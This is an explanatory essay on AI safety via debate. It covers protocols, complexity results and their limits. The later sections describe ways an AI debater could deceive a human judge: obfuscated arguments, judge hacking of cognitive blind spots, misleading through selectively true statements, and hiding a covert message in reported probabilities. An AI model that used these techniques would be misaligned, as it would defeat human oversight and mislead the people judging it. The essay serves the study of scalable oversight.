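| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge has reasoned correctly, but a majority finds that the contract was valid, a majority finds that it was breached, and a majority finds the defendant not liable. The defendant loses if the court counts votes on the reasons and wins if it counts votes on the outcome. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No rule can guarantee a complete and consistent set of answers from every combination of consistent judges if it gives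 every judge the same weight, decides each question only by the votes on it, and handles all questions in the same way.

A court can avoid this problem by deciding in advance to count only the judges' votes on the reasons or only their votes on the outcome. Counting votes on the reasons gives the losing party a consistent explanation, while counting votes on the outcome avoids making a defendant pay when two of the three judges think the defendant owes nothing.

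### Does argument run out?

The American philosopher Robert Fogelin argued in 1985 that some disagreements are too deep for argument to settle. Normally, people who argue share many background beliefs and preferences, so one person's reasons can count as reasons for the other. In a deep disagreement, each side's reasons depend on basic commitments that the other rejects. Fogelin thought this could happen even when both parties were well informed, consistent and free of prejudice.

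One of his examples was racial quotas. He thought the dispute depended on whether groups, or only individuals, can have moral claims. The same question lies behind part of the COMPAS dispute. Someone who thinks society owes something to Black defendants as a group has a reason to care about the group's error rate that a strict individualist lacks. Hedden says it is not obvious that fairness is owed to groups at all.

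The American philosopher John Rawls gave a less dramatic explanation in *Political Liberalism* (1993). Reasonable people disagree, he wrote, because of the "burdens of judgment". The evidence on moral and political questions is complicated. People who agree about which considerations matter may weigh them differently, partly because they have led different lives. The concepts are vague, and there are often good reasons on both sides. People can therefore disagree without being stupid or selfish, and without their basic commitments clashing. Rawls concluded that citizens should look for political principles that people with different outlooks can all accept. AI mediators on political questions try to do something similar on a smaller scale.

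Fogelin's view is harder to establish than Rawls's. If every argument so far has failed, the disagreement may be deep, or nobody may have found the right argument yet. Moral disputes also depend on facts more than the parties sometimes realise. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that COMPAS predicts arrests, and that police may arrest Black people more often than white people who commit the same offences. If so, part of the gap between 51% and 39% comes from policing, and a score that predicts arrests accurately could still exaggerate how dangerous Black defendants are. Northpointe's defenders would have reason to worry about that even under their own idea of fairness.

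Reasoning can also show people that their values conflict. Suppose the commissioner votes against spending $5 million on a crash barrier that would prevent one death, because it costs too much, but votes to spend $20 million on a similar barrier elsewhere that would also prevent one. A computer could find this inconsistency in the county's accounts. Unless the commissioner can point to a relevant difference between the two roads, one of the votes has to change. Logic doesn't determine which one, and the commissioner could restore consistency by refusing to pay for either barrier.

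Moral realists, who believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, reply that disagreement does not show there is no right answer. Mathematicians disagreed about Mochizuki's proof for years without anyone concluding that it was neither right nor wrong. Realists can also point out that most people once accepted slavery and almost nobody defends it now, although wars and laws contributed to that change as well as arguments. Björnsson points out in *The significance of ethical disagreement for theories of ethical thought and talk* that the variety of people's moral judgements is a problem both for theories that treat these judgements as beliefs and for theories that do not.

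Realism is compatible with Hume's gap, because an argument can need a moral premise and that premise can be true. But even if the realists are right, the engineer and the commissioner need a method they both trust for finding out which premise is true. Nobody has a method that checks moral premises the way the kernel of a proof assistant checks proofs.

People who disagree about values can still calculate what each premise would commit them to, and how far apart they are. In the concert example, the town should forbid the concert if an hour of lost sleep is more than four times as bad as an hour of music is good, and allow it if it is less. Two councillors arguing about noise can ask each other whether they think it is more or less than four times as bad. With the imaginary risk tool, people can ask whether equal error rates are worth wrongly flagging 12 more people. They may give different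 answers, and someone who believes in a right to sleep will object to the question about the concert altogether. But they will know what they disagree about, and can argue about that or put it to a vote.

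## How does AI debate reduce a dispute to something a judge can check?

A judge who can't follow a long argument may still be able to check one step of it, if someone points out the step that matters. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed that AI systems could point out such steps by arguing against each other. The researchers wanted a way to train systems on questions too hard for a person to judge directly.

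### The rules of the game

Both debaters see the question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum (one debater's gain is the other's loss), so they can't both benefit from misleading the judge. The debaters can be two copies of the same model. Developers would train them by having them play many games and rewarding the winner. After training, a user can get an answer without a debate.

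In Irving and colleagues' example, two debaters, Alice and Bob, advise a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt sure of Bali after Bob's first statement, then sure of Alaska after Alice's reply, so the debate should continue until one debater has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind.

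The full case for Bali would also cover beaches, prices and every other destination, but the debaters follow only one line of argument. If Alice had responded to Bob's objection by switching to Hawaii, she would have lost, because Bob had already defeated her first answer. This rule makes sense for strong players, since a debater who knew that Hawaii was best should have started with it, though it would be strange for friends planning a trip. A judge can learn from a single line of argument much as a beginner can learn something about two Go professionals by watching one game and counting the score, without understanding the moves.

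Unlike lawyers, the debaters choose what to argue for, and both may give the same answer. Judges in debating competitions penalise a team that leaves a point unanswered, but in AI debate a debater needs to refute only one of its opponent's points. This rule could be unfair to a case built from many weak clues, so the debaters may have to say how confident they are in each point. An opponent can then attack a weak point only if the other side has overstated its confidence in it.

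The method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar has to keep every later statement consistent with the lie, while an honest opponent has to find only one that fails. If the claim is true, the best way to win is to tell the truth. Irving and colleagues treat whether it is true as an empirical question, and the answer may vary with the kind of question being debated.

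### Halving a trillion steps

We can prove that the honest debater wins when the dispute is about a computation. Suppose Alice and Bob start with 7 and repeatedly multiply by 3, keeping only the last two digits. After eight steps, Alice has 97 and Bob has 27. The judge asks what each of them had after four steps instead of redoing all eight.

| Step the judge asks about | Alice | Bob | Where the dispute must lie |
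|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 97 | 27 | Between steps 0 and 8 |
| 4 | 67 | 67 | Between steps 4 and 8 |
| 6 | 33 | 03 | Between steps 4 and 6 |
| 5 | 11 | 01 | Between steps 4 and 5 |

They agree on 67 at step 4 and disagree about step 5. The judge multiplies 67 by 3, gets 201, and rules for Bob.

Alice can't escape by changing her story. Bob, who is honest, agrees with her only when she gives the true number, so the disputed stretch always begins with a true number and ends with a false one that Alice gave. When the stretch has shrunk to a single step, that step must be wrong. If Alice were honest instead, all her numbers would be true, and any step Bob forced her to defend would be correct.

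Each question halves the stretch of computation in dispute, so doubling the computation's length adds only one question. A judge who checked one step a second would need about 35,000 years to check a computation of 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) steps. With two debaters, the judge asks 40 questions and checks one step.

The same method works for totals. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,499 prime numbers below a million, one too many. The judge asks her how many are below 500,000 and how many are above. If her two figures add up to 78,499, at least one of them is wrong, and Bob says which. After at most 20 halvings, her false claim is about whether a single number is prime, and the judge tests that number.

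Computer scientists have built systems that settle disputes this way. A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly, and some blockchains also run programs that control money. *Arbitrum* (Kalodner, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2018) is designed to avoid having every computer on the network repeat every step of every program. Instead, a few "managers" run the program, and any of them can announce a result and put down a deposit. Another manager can challenge the result within a time limit by also putting down a deposit. The first manager then splits the claim into two claims of half the length, the challenger picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until they reach a single instruction. The first manager has to prove what that instruction does, and the network checks the proof. The loser forfeits the deposit, half to the winner and half to the network. A manager who misses a deadline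 also loses, because otherwise a liar could stop answering.

One honest manager is enough to keep a false result from being accepted. *BoLD* (2024) describes a later protocol for the same job, which picks the correct claim from a set of competing claims. These systems show that halving is practical when the judge is a machine executing one instruction of a program, but they provide little evidence about whether a person can judge the last step of an argument in English.

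### Alternating moves and PSPACE

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time to find out how much a debate could settle in principle. On its own, this judge can answer the questions in the class P, and if one debater may show it a piece of evidence, such as an exam timetable without clashes, it can answer those in NP.

A second debater lets the judge decide more claims. Suppose a registrar claims that the exams fit into eight sessions but not seven. The registrar shows a timetable with eight sessions, and a student who knows of one with seven shows it in reply. The judge can check either timetable quickly. If the student is an ideal opponent and shows no timetable, then none with seven sessions exists. Each further reply seems to extend what the judge can decide, and with a polynomial number of replies the judge can decide everything in PSPACE.

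Debaters can narrow a dispute about a computation to one step by repeatedly halving the disputed stretch. Suppose the computation needs 1,000 bits of memory. That memory has only 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, so a computation that runs for longer than that must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. Any computation that finishes therefore does so within 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, and 1,000 halvings are enough to reach a single step. Each midpoint takes 1,000 bits to write down, so the judge reads about a million bits. A computer could read that many in an instant, even though none could ever run 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps.

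Debate before such a judge can't settle questions outside PSPACE because, as with Hex, a computer with enough time could play through every possible debate, reusing the same memory, and work out who has a winning strategy.

This mathematics is much older than AI debate. In *Alternation* (1981), Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer studied an imaginary machine in which two players take turns making the choices, one trying to get the answer yes and the other no. They proved that such a machine can solve in polynomial time exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial space.

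In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that one debater is enough for PSPACE if the judge can toss coins and ask unpredictable questions. But his method turns the disputed question into equations between polynomials, and nobody knows how to do that with an argument about holidays. An opponent is still useful for such arguments because they can object to a statement in any language that the judge understands.

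Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian studied judges who question each of the two debaters in private. *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* summarises their results. If each debater speaks only once, at the same time as the other, the judge can decide exactly the questions in PSPACE. If the debaters take many turns, the judge can decide every question a computer could answer in exponential time, a class that includes all of PSPACE and is probably larger.

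*Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995) describes a voter who has time for only a few sound bites of a debate between two candidates. If the candidates use the right format, the voter can pick the sound bites at random and still be nearly certain who won. The voter has to hear the same number of bits however long the question is.

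Ran Canetti and colleagues brought the idea closer to practice in *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) by building a working version for ordinary Windows programs. In their scheme, a weak computer sends a job to several servers it doesn't trust and gets the right answer as long as one of them is honest. In a forum post, *Introducing Arbitrum, a new layer 2 solution*, Arbitrum's developers credit Canetti and colleagues with the halving procedure. Gezer (2026) extended the theory in *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error*, proving that a judge can settle any question in P with a fixed amount of memory, a fixed number of coin tosses and an arbitrarily small chance of error.

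### Pointing to the error

Halving takes many rounds, and a human judge's time is limited. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked how few bits a judge has to read. They used cross-examination, which OpenAI researchers Barnes, Christiano and colleagues had described earlier in *Writeup*. One debater writes out an entire computation, and the other points to a single mistake in it.

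We can write any computation of fixed length as a circuit, which is a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. Suppose a county closes a bridge if its load rating is too low, or if it has a crack and the crack is in a critical beam. This rule needs two gates:

- An AND gate outputs 1 if there is a crack and it is in a critical beam.
- An OR gate outputs 1, meaning "close", if the AND gate outputs 1 or the rating is too low.

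The bridge's rating is fine, but a critical beam is cracked, so the bridge should close. Alice wants it to stay open, and she has to write down a value for each gate. If she writes 1 for the AND gate and 0 for the OR gate, Bob can point to the OR gate, which should be 1. If she writes 0 for both, the OR gate's value follows from its inputs, but Bob can point to the AND gate, which should be 1. Bob would have no error to point to if all her values were correct, but then she would have to accept that the bridge should close, because any set of values that gives the wrong final answer has at least one wrong gate.

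The judge reads which gate Bob means, then that gate's output and its two inputs. In a circuit with 2³⁰ gates, about a billion, it takes 30 bits to name one gate and three more to check it, so the judge reads 33 bits. In general the number is at most

log₂(number of gates) + 3

Alice has to write roughly a billion bits (134 megabytes) and Bob has to find the mistake among them, but the judge looks only at that mistake.

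This wouldn't work directly for a computation of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, because Alice couldn't write it all down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have the two debaters hold an ordinary debate first, for example by repeatedly halving the computation. Alice then writes out the steps the judge would have taken to evaluate that debate, and Bob points to a mistake in them. For any problem in PSPACE, the judge therefore needs only a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question.

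They also proved that the judge can't do much better. If the answer can depend on every one of n bits, the judge must read at least log₂ n of them, which is about 20 when n is a million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite this figure as what verification would take in practice, but it is only the minimum. For the same n, if evaluating the original debate takes n² gates, their method needs 43 bits, which is still very few. Letting the judge toss coins would lower the minimum by at most about three bits. This doesn't contradict Condon and colleagues, who let the voter read the whole question and counted only the bits read from the debate.

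Bits are also a poor measure of human effort. A person might need a second to check an AND gate and a week to check one lemma. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem whether a judge would need to read so little in debates between real language models.

### What the proofs assume

The first assumption is that the debaters have unlimited computing power and never miss a winning move. In the dispute over 2⁴⁰ steps, Bob has to know the correct state at each midpoint, which normally means running the whole computation himself. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras objected in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the 2018 proposal required the honest debater to simulate AI systems for exponentially many steps. A real debater can't do that, and may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake.

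The judge must get the last step right. In the multiplication example, a judge who works out 67 × 3 as 211 will rule for Alice, even though Bob answered honestly. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that a person can get even a small prescribed check wrong. They add that formal work on debate usually treats the human's judgments as the definition of what is correct, which rules out judge error by assumption.

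Zhang and colleagues study a person who questions a single AI system, and their example shows how much an opponent contributes. In it, an organiser wants to know whether a conference schedule has any conflicts. If the schedule must meet 400 requirements and violates one, the organiser has a 1 in 400 chance of finding the violation by checking one requirement at random. An opponent who knows which requirement is violated can point to it, so the organiser needs only one check.

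The simple halving method also requires each step to have only one possible result. Suppose the computation simulates 40 tosses of a fair coin, and Alice reports 40 heads. The chance of 40 heads is about 1 in 1.1 trillion, but Bob can't point to a false step because any one toss could have come up heads. The debaters could agree in advance on a list of random numbers to use, which would make every step predictable again, but Irving and colleagues doubt that real systems could learn to play that version. They left open how to debate a random process naturally.

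Some arguments also don't split neatly into steps. An engineer's opinion of a bridge may depend on dozens of clues taken together. One debater can summarise the clues and the other can attack any part of the summary. This works perfectly if the clues' weights simply add up, but Irving and colleagues don't know whether it works when the clues combine in more complicated ways.

### Can the debaters learn to play?

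A winning strategy for the honest side is useful only if training finds it. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory explaining why self-play, in which a system trains against itself, should settle on the best strategy. In one failure they described, both debaters could become honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then one could start lying again and win for a while. They argued that the same uncertainty applies to every game learned through self-play, and that self-play had worked very well for Go and chess.

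In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object mainly that theoretical work on debate has focused on whether a judge can check an answer and has largely ignored how a model learns to give the right one. They also doubt that future AI systems will surpass people mainly at enormous computations, and think it more likely that these systems will have learned facts about the world that people haven't.

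In their model, the debaters face one question after another. They have to work out the judge's standards from the verdicts, and nobody tells them the true answers. In one example, the same yes-or-no question comes up every day. The Proposer gives an answer and one of two arguments. The judge reaches the true answer if the argument is the strong one, whatever the Responder says, but believes the Responder if it is the weak one. The Proposer doesn't know which argument is strong, so it picks an answer and an argument at random and keeps them until it loses.

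If the Responder always contradicts, the Proposer loses 1.5 times on average before it finds the right answer and the strong argument. If the Responder always agrees, the Proposer has a 1 in 4 chance of starting with the wrong answer and the weak argument, in which case the judge approves the wrong answer every day.

If we measure a Responder only by how many rounds it is guaranteed to win, it has no reason to contradict, because the Proposer might be right every time and the number is zero either way. Lechner and colleagues propose counting only the losses that the Responder could have avoided, which makes contradicting the better strategy. This is a sensible correction to the theory, though it may matter less in training. In the example, a Responder that contradicts never does worse than one that agrees and sometimes does better, so ordinary rewards for winning would also favour contradicting.

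The second example is meant to show that competition can fail even with the better measure. One question keeps coming back, and the judge always gives the true answer to it. The other questions all have the answer "no", but to win them the Proposer has to guess which of two arguments the judge will accept, and in the worst case it loses half of them. A Proposer that also kept guessing at the recurring question forever would have an equally good worst-case record, and could be wrong half the time. Debaters who cooperated would make at most one mistake. But so would a competitive Proposer that remembered the judge's first verdict, and it would have the same worst-case record as the one that kept guessing. So the example shows that competition allows this failure, but doesn't show that competition causes it.

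Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers look into training debaters to cooperate. In 2018, Irving and colleagues had considered rewarding both debaters for honesty but decided against it, because the judge has no independent test of honesty and the two could agree on a false story. That is a strong reply when the debaters may be untrustworthy, which is the case debate was designed for. But it doesn't answer the broader objection, since a proof that honesty wins among ideal players doesn't show that training will produce such players. Lechner and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found efficient ways for debaters to learn good strategies, but both assumed that the best play already leads to the right answer. They also proved that a few wrong verdicts can cause disproportionately many mistakes.

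*Refereed Learning* (2025) studies a related setting in which the judge is a learner who wants to assess AI models without seeing inside them. It shows that the judge can do this more accurately and efficiently with help from two competing experts, one of whom is honest.

### How much has to be formal?

Leibniz needed a dictionary of every concept before anyone could calculate, and Lean needs a formal definition of everything in a theorem. Debate needs much less shared language, because the judge only has to understand the statement the debaters end up disagreeing about.

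Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice claims that Lemma 23.8 on page 1729 contains the first mistake. Bob says the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. They narrow the dispute to one small inference, which the judge may be able to check without knowing what its terms mean, just as a reader could follow Frege's rules without knowing what a truck is. Alice can't keep moving the dispute to other pages because she has committed to where the first mistake is. Irving and colleagues expected this story to make readers uneasy, and asked whether people are good at checking sentences full of words they don't know.

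The debaters don't have to agree on all their premises in advance. Suppose two AI systems had debated the 2014 load rating of the Fern Hollow Bridge, with one defending the 26-ton limit and the other objecting that the asphalt was nearly twice as thick as the calculation assumed. The judge could have checked the objection by having someone measure the asphalt, without needing to understand how steel legs behave under compression.

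That measurement plays the same role as Lean's kernel. Both sides have to accept it, and the judge has to be able to carry it out. Irving and colleagues give the example of two debaters arguing about whether a coin landed heads. If the judge never sees the coin, the debate is useless, however clever the debaters are.

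## When can a dishonest debater still win?

When Alice claimed one prime too many below a million, Bob could expose her because he could count the primes in each half of the range. If he had known her total was wrong but had been unable to count, he would have had to guess which half to challenge. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that when people debated physics questions, the dishonest debater could often force the honest one to guess in this way.

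### Knowing that a mistake exists but not where

Mathematicians can often prove that a number is not prime without finding any of its factors. For example, if n is an odd prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by n leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. Such tests are quick even for RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a challenge, yet nobody knows a practical way to find its factors.

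Suppose Alice says that RSA-2048 is prime. If it weren't, it would have a factor between 2 and its square root, so she splits that range in two and claims that neither half contains a factor. Bob can use a primality test to show that one of these claims is false, but he would have to factor the number to know which. If he guesses, Alice splits the half he picks, and after 20 rounds the chance that all his guesses were right is about one in a million. By then they are almost certainly arguing about a range with no factor in it, so Alice wins.

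Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool a judge, since Bob could explain that factoring is hard and that his failure to find a factor therefore means little. No such explanation was available in their physics examples. For every question they were studying, including ones about icebergs and a ball on a string, they could build a false argument they saw no way to distinguish from an honest one. These are obfuscated arguments, which a debater has broken into many plausible steps, with a flaw that neither side can feasibly locate.

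They also give a general recipe. Say that Alice wants the judge to believe a bridge is safe, and Bob knows it is not. Alice picks something that neither of them knows, such as whether the builders used high-grade steel, and makes two claims:

- The builders used high-grade steel.
- If they used high-grade steel, the bridge is safe.

If the steel was high-grade, the second claim is false, because the bridge is unsafe anyway. If it wasn't, the first claim is false. Bob can't tell which claim to attack. Alice can defend each claim with two more of the same kind, and after ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

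The judge can't side with Bob just because he insists that there must be a mistake somewhere, since a dishonest Bob could say the same about any long, honest argument. Checking a few steps doesn't help much either, because almost every step in the dishonest argument is correct too.

Bob may be confident for excellent reasons that he can't convey. A physicist who has solved hundreds of similar problems may be 90% sure of an answer but unable to write out an argument that a layperson could check line by line. Barnes and Christiano think such cases are common.

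The evidence comes from a small group's experience. The group had not systematically shown the false arguments to other experts to see whether they would spot the flaws. But the recipe doesn't depend on physics, and it shows that the problem is more than a lack of skill on Bob's part. The group concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for someone to search for flaws, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to overturn it. Later protocols rely on one of these conditions.

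### Writing the whole argument out

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023, takes the first way out. Alice has to write down her entire argument in steps that a person could check, so Bob can find the flaw. Neither debater needs to do much more work than it takes to solve the problem, and an honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Human judges make a fixed number of judgments, however long the argument is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine training a model to draft legal contracts by showing a human rater only a few sentences of each.

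The protocol also handles coin tosses, which the simple halving method could not. At each random step, Alice states a probability, and the two debaters each supply a number between 0 and 1. They add the numbers and drop the whole-number part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. The step is a "yes" if the result is no larger than Alice's probability. Neither debater can rig the result alone, so Bob only has to check that Alice's probabilities are right.

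The drawback is that the full argument has to be short enough to write down, but the original hope was to debate arguments far too long for that.

### Putting odds on every step

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) revisited that hope and made Bob's task easier. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this on the chosen subclaim until they reach a claim a person can judge. If Alice was right about the direction of Bob's error, she gains in proportion to its size.

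Now suppose Alice offers a false argument with 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each step a 99% chance of being right and still maintain that the conclusion is false, because he is sure that one step fails. Whichever step Alice picks is probably right, in which case Bob's estimate is off by one percentage point and she gains almost nothing. She can benefit from an obfuscated argument only if she can find the flaw herself.

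A dishonest Bob could do the same to an honest 100-step argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee that an honest Alice wins only if her argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a small chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. When 100 steps must all hold, ρ is 100, because even if each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong, it can still be certain that one of them is. If Alice can find only unstable arguments for a true conclusion, she loses, because the design rejects some good answers to avoid accepting bad ones.

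The guarantee has other limits. It holds on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's. The proof also allows Bob extra computing that grows with 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims at each stage. With ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion.

The first version of the theorem was wrong because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities (the chance that one subclaim is true given the others). Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, fixed it and became coauthors of the paper.

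In *When Debate Fails*, a paper from a symposium of the AI association AAAI, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train real models to play this game. Their debaters were Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, and larger commercial models judged the final claims. After every round of debates, they trained the model playing Bob to give more accurate probabilities. Every fifth round, they also rewarded the model playing Alice for exposing Bob's errors.

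Neither Alice nor Bob learned much. Bob's estimates stayed around 60% accurate, with no clear upward trend, and Alice's behaviour hardly changed during training. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, her subclaims had little to do with the claims they should have supported, and Bob's probabilities all stayed near 50%.

Guan and Hou's experiment shows that a reward for the right behaviour is of little use to models that can't yet break a claim into relevant parts. They conclude that a strategy can be the best one in theory without training ever reaching it, and that this failure is structural rather than a matter of scale. Their results don't establish that, because they also list small models, shallow debates and noisy judging as likely causes. They never tested obfuscated arguments, so the experiment doesn't show whether the protocol defeats them.

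### Arguments that one error can overturn

Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen drop the probabilities in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob may object that her conclusion is too sensitive to these answers, and if he is right, she loses immediately. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with odds that depend on how much the conclusion relies on each one, and the debate moves to the one he picked.

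One example is a research claim that we would accept if a majority of the sound papers in a field supported it. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers do, but there is no majority. Then at most 49 papers support the claim, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66.

| Papers that Alice says support the claim | Fewest she must be wrong about, if there is no majority | Chance that one random check finds such a paper |
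|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 | 17 | 17/66, about 26% |
| 50 of 99 | 1 | 1/50, or 2% |

If Alice says that two thirds of the papers support her, a random check exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/4, even if Bob doesn't know which papers are bad. If she says that only 50 of 99 do, he might have to check all 50, so under the rules he can reject the argument as too fragile. He can reject it even if exactly 50 papers do support the claim, and Alice then has to find another argument or give up.

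Whether a paper is sound may itself depend on 99 further claims, and each of those on 99 more. Three such levels give 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom. But if Alice has a two-thirds majority at every level, each random choice has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a claim she is lying about. One debate therefore catches her with probability at least 1 in 64 (1/4³), and 300 debates catch her at least once with probability above 99%.

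Under the new rules, being honest is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and this guarantee holds for every individual question. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable than under the 2025 protocol, in which Bob has to adapt to Alice. Nobody has yet reported training models with the new rules.

They also proved that no other protocol could do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box, meaning that it can ask for judgments but has no access to how people reach them. Suppose an honest Bob and the judge work as a team and can see Alice's whole argument. If the argument has three levels, each with a sensitivity of 4, then however the team chooses its checks, there is a set of bottom-level judgments that would reverse the conclusion if changed. With m checks, the team has at most an m in 64 chance of examining any judgment in that set. To be right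 90% of the time, it needs more than 50 checks. These include judgments that Bob predicts himself, so the result is compatible with doubly-efficient debate, in which people judge very little but the debaters work through everything.

The bound means that better rules alone won't solve the problem of fragile arguments. Adi Shamir's equations avoid limits of this kind for computations, but applying them to human judgment would require something like reading the program that a judge's mind runs. Li and colleagues find this implausible, but leave open whether relaxing the black-box assumption less drastically might help.

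Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard the restriction as natural, because we should be suspicious of any conclusion that rests on many imprecise judgments and would fall if one of them changed. That is a good rule for weighing scientific papers, but many conclusions that matter for safety would also fall if one judgment changed. A bridge's load rating depends on its weakest part, so if the bridge has a thousand beams, one weak beam makes the claim "every beam is strong enough" false, and the claim's sensitivity is 1,000. Contracts, which are their own example, are similar, and they mention that misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. For such claims, somebody still has to check every part or find an argument of a different kind, such as one based on driving a heavy test truck across the bridge.

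Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, reached much the same condition through a different approach. They object that debate needs two equally able systems, one of them truthful, so they have a judge question a single system instead. This works if the result would still hold with a small fraction of wrong judgments, because the judge then needs only spot checks. When a procedure isn't robust enough, they suggest asking several people each question and taking the majority answer, which helps only if those people don't all make the same mistake.

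### Judges with blind spots

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reviews earlier research showing that even trained judges anchor on the first number they hear and make errors in statistical reasoning. Random errors do limited harm because repeating a question tends to average them out, but systematic errors recur each time, and a debater can steer the argument towards them.

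Debaters can learn to exploit a judge's blind spots without intending to, because training rewards the arguments that win. Researchers call this judge hacking. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that when developers train AI systems to satisfy human reviewers, the remaining mistakes are likely to be the ones those reviewers are worst at catching.

In his forum post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Irving asks whether the rules of debate could allow for systematic errors by the judge. He assumes that the judge is wrong about at most a small fraction ε of questions, say 1 in 1,000, and that nobody knows which. Bob may overrule the judge on any set of questions up to that fraction. Alice wins only if her argument survives whatever Bob overrules, so an argument that depends on a single blind spot should lose.

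A copy of Bob, saved at the start, decides whether to trust each of the judge's answers, so that Bob can't overrule whichever ones hurt him. The copy doesn't remember its earlier decisions. The judge's side can test it on a sample of questions to check that it doesn't reject too many answers.

An error rate of 1 in 1,000 depends on which questions are counted. People may be wrong about one in a thousand of the questions they ordinarily meet, but trained debaters may bring them almost only the ones they get wrong. Irving points out that developers can observe the questions debaters produce, but developers would still have to assume that judges answer nearly all of them correctly.

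In the discussion, Wei Dai asked how an experiment could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answer to compare with the judge's. Irving's side replied that teams of experts with more time can check some of the answers. They also suggested raising ε until the method stops being useful and then lowering it a little, an option they called not amazing. This would set ε by what keeps the method useful, and the judges' actual error rate may be higher.

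Another comment used the halting problem to raise the worry that Bob might have too much power. In a debate about whether a bridge is safe, for instance, judgments about that bridge are a tiny fraction of all the judgments people make, so Bob could strike out every one of them, and Alice could never show that the bridge is safe. The fraction Bob can strike out has to cover the judge's real mistakes without letting him erase the evidence, and nobody has shown how to choose the set of questions to achieve both.

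The more familiar remedy is a jury, with several people judging each debate, which Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, proposed in a talk titled *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* If each of 11 jurors has a 70% chance of being right and they err independently, the majority is right 92% of the time. But a jury does worse than a single judge when each juror is more likely to be wrong than right. If a debater finds a question on which each juror has only a 30% chance of being right, the majority is right 8% of the time.

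A jury can be harder to mislead when its members make different mistakes. A misleading diagram might fool most structural engineers because they all learned the same convention, while an accountant might ask what it leaves out. Adding eleven more engineers to the first would help little. The accountant may be a worse judge of bridges but still improve the jury. This variety is harder to find among AI judges. The three best judges in *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small language models, shared a tendency to accept wrong answers, which accounted for roughly 60–65% of their errors.

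Choosing jurors for variety can also add errors, if some of them get most questions wrong. A debater with enough practice might still find an argument that fools every profession at once. A varied jury makes such an argument harder to find, but no one has proved how much harder.

### Misleading a judge with true statements

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can use a debate to influence what the judge believes about something else, even if she makes only accurate statements and the judge reaches the correct verdict. In their example, Alice correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe, and proves it with evidence selected to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge rules correctly but also forms an opinion about who is to blame, a question nobody debated.

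A question with several correct answers offers the same opportunity. If a county has ten unsafe bridges and asks an AI system to name one, the system could answer truthfully every time while always choosing a bridge in the same district to embarrass a particular commissioner.

Holland and colleagues prove a version of this for doubly-efficient debate with random steps. Alice hides a yes-or-no message in the probabilities she reports, raising each one by a tiny amount for "yes" and lowering it by the same amount for "no". An honest Bob can't successfully object to any single report, because each is accurate enough. But the amount of information the transcript reveals about the message grows in proportion to the number of steps.

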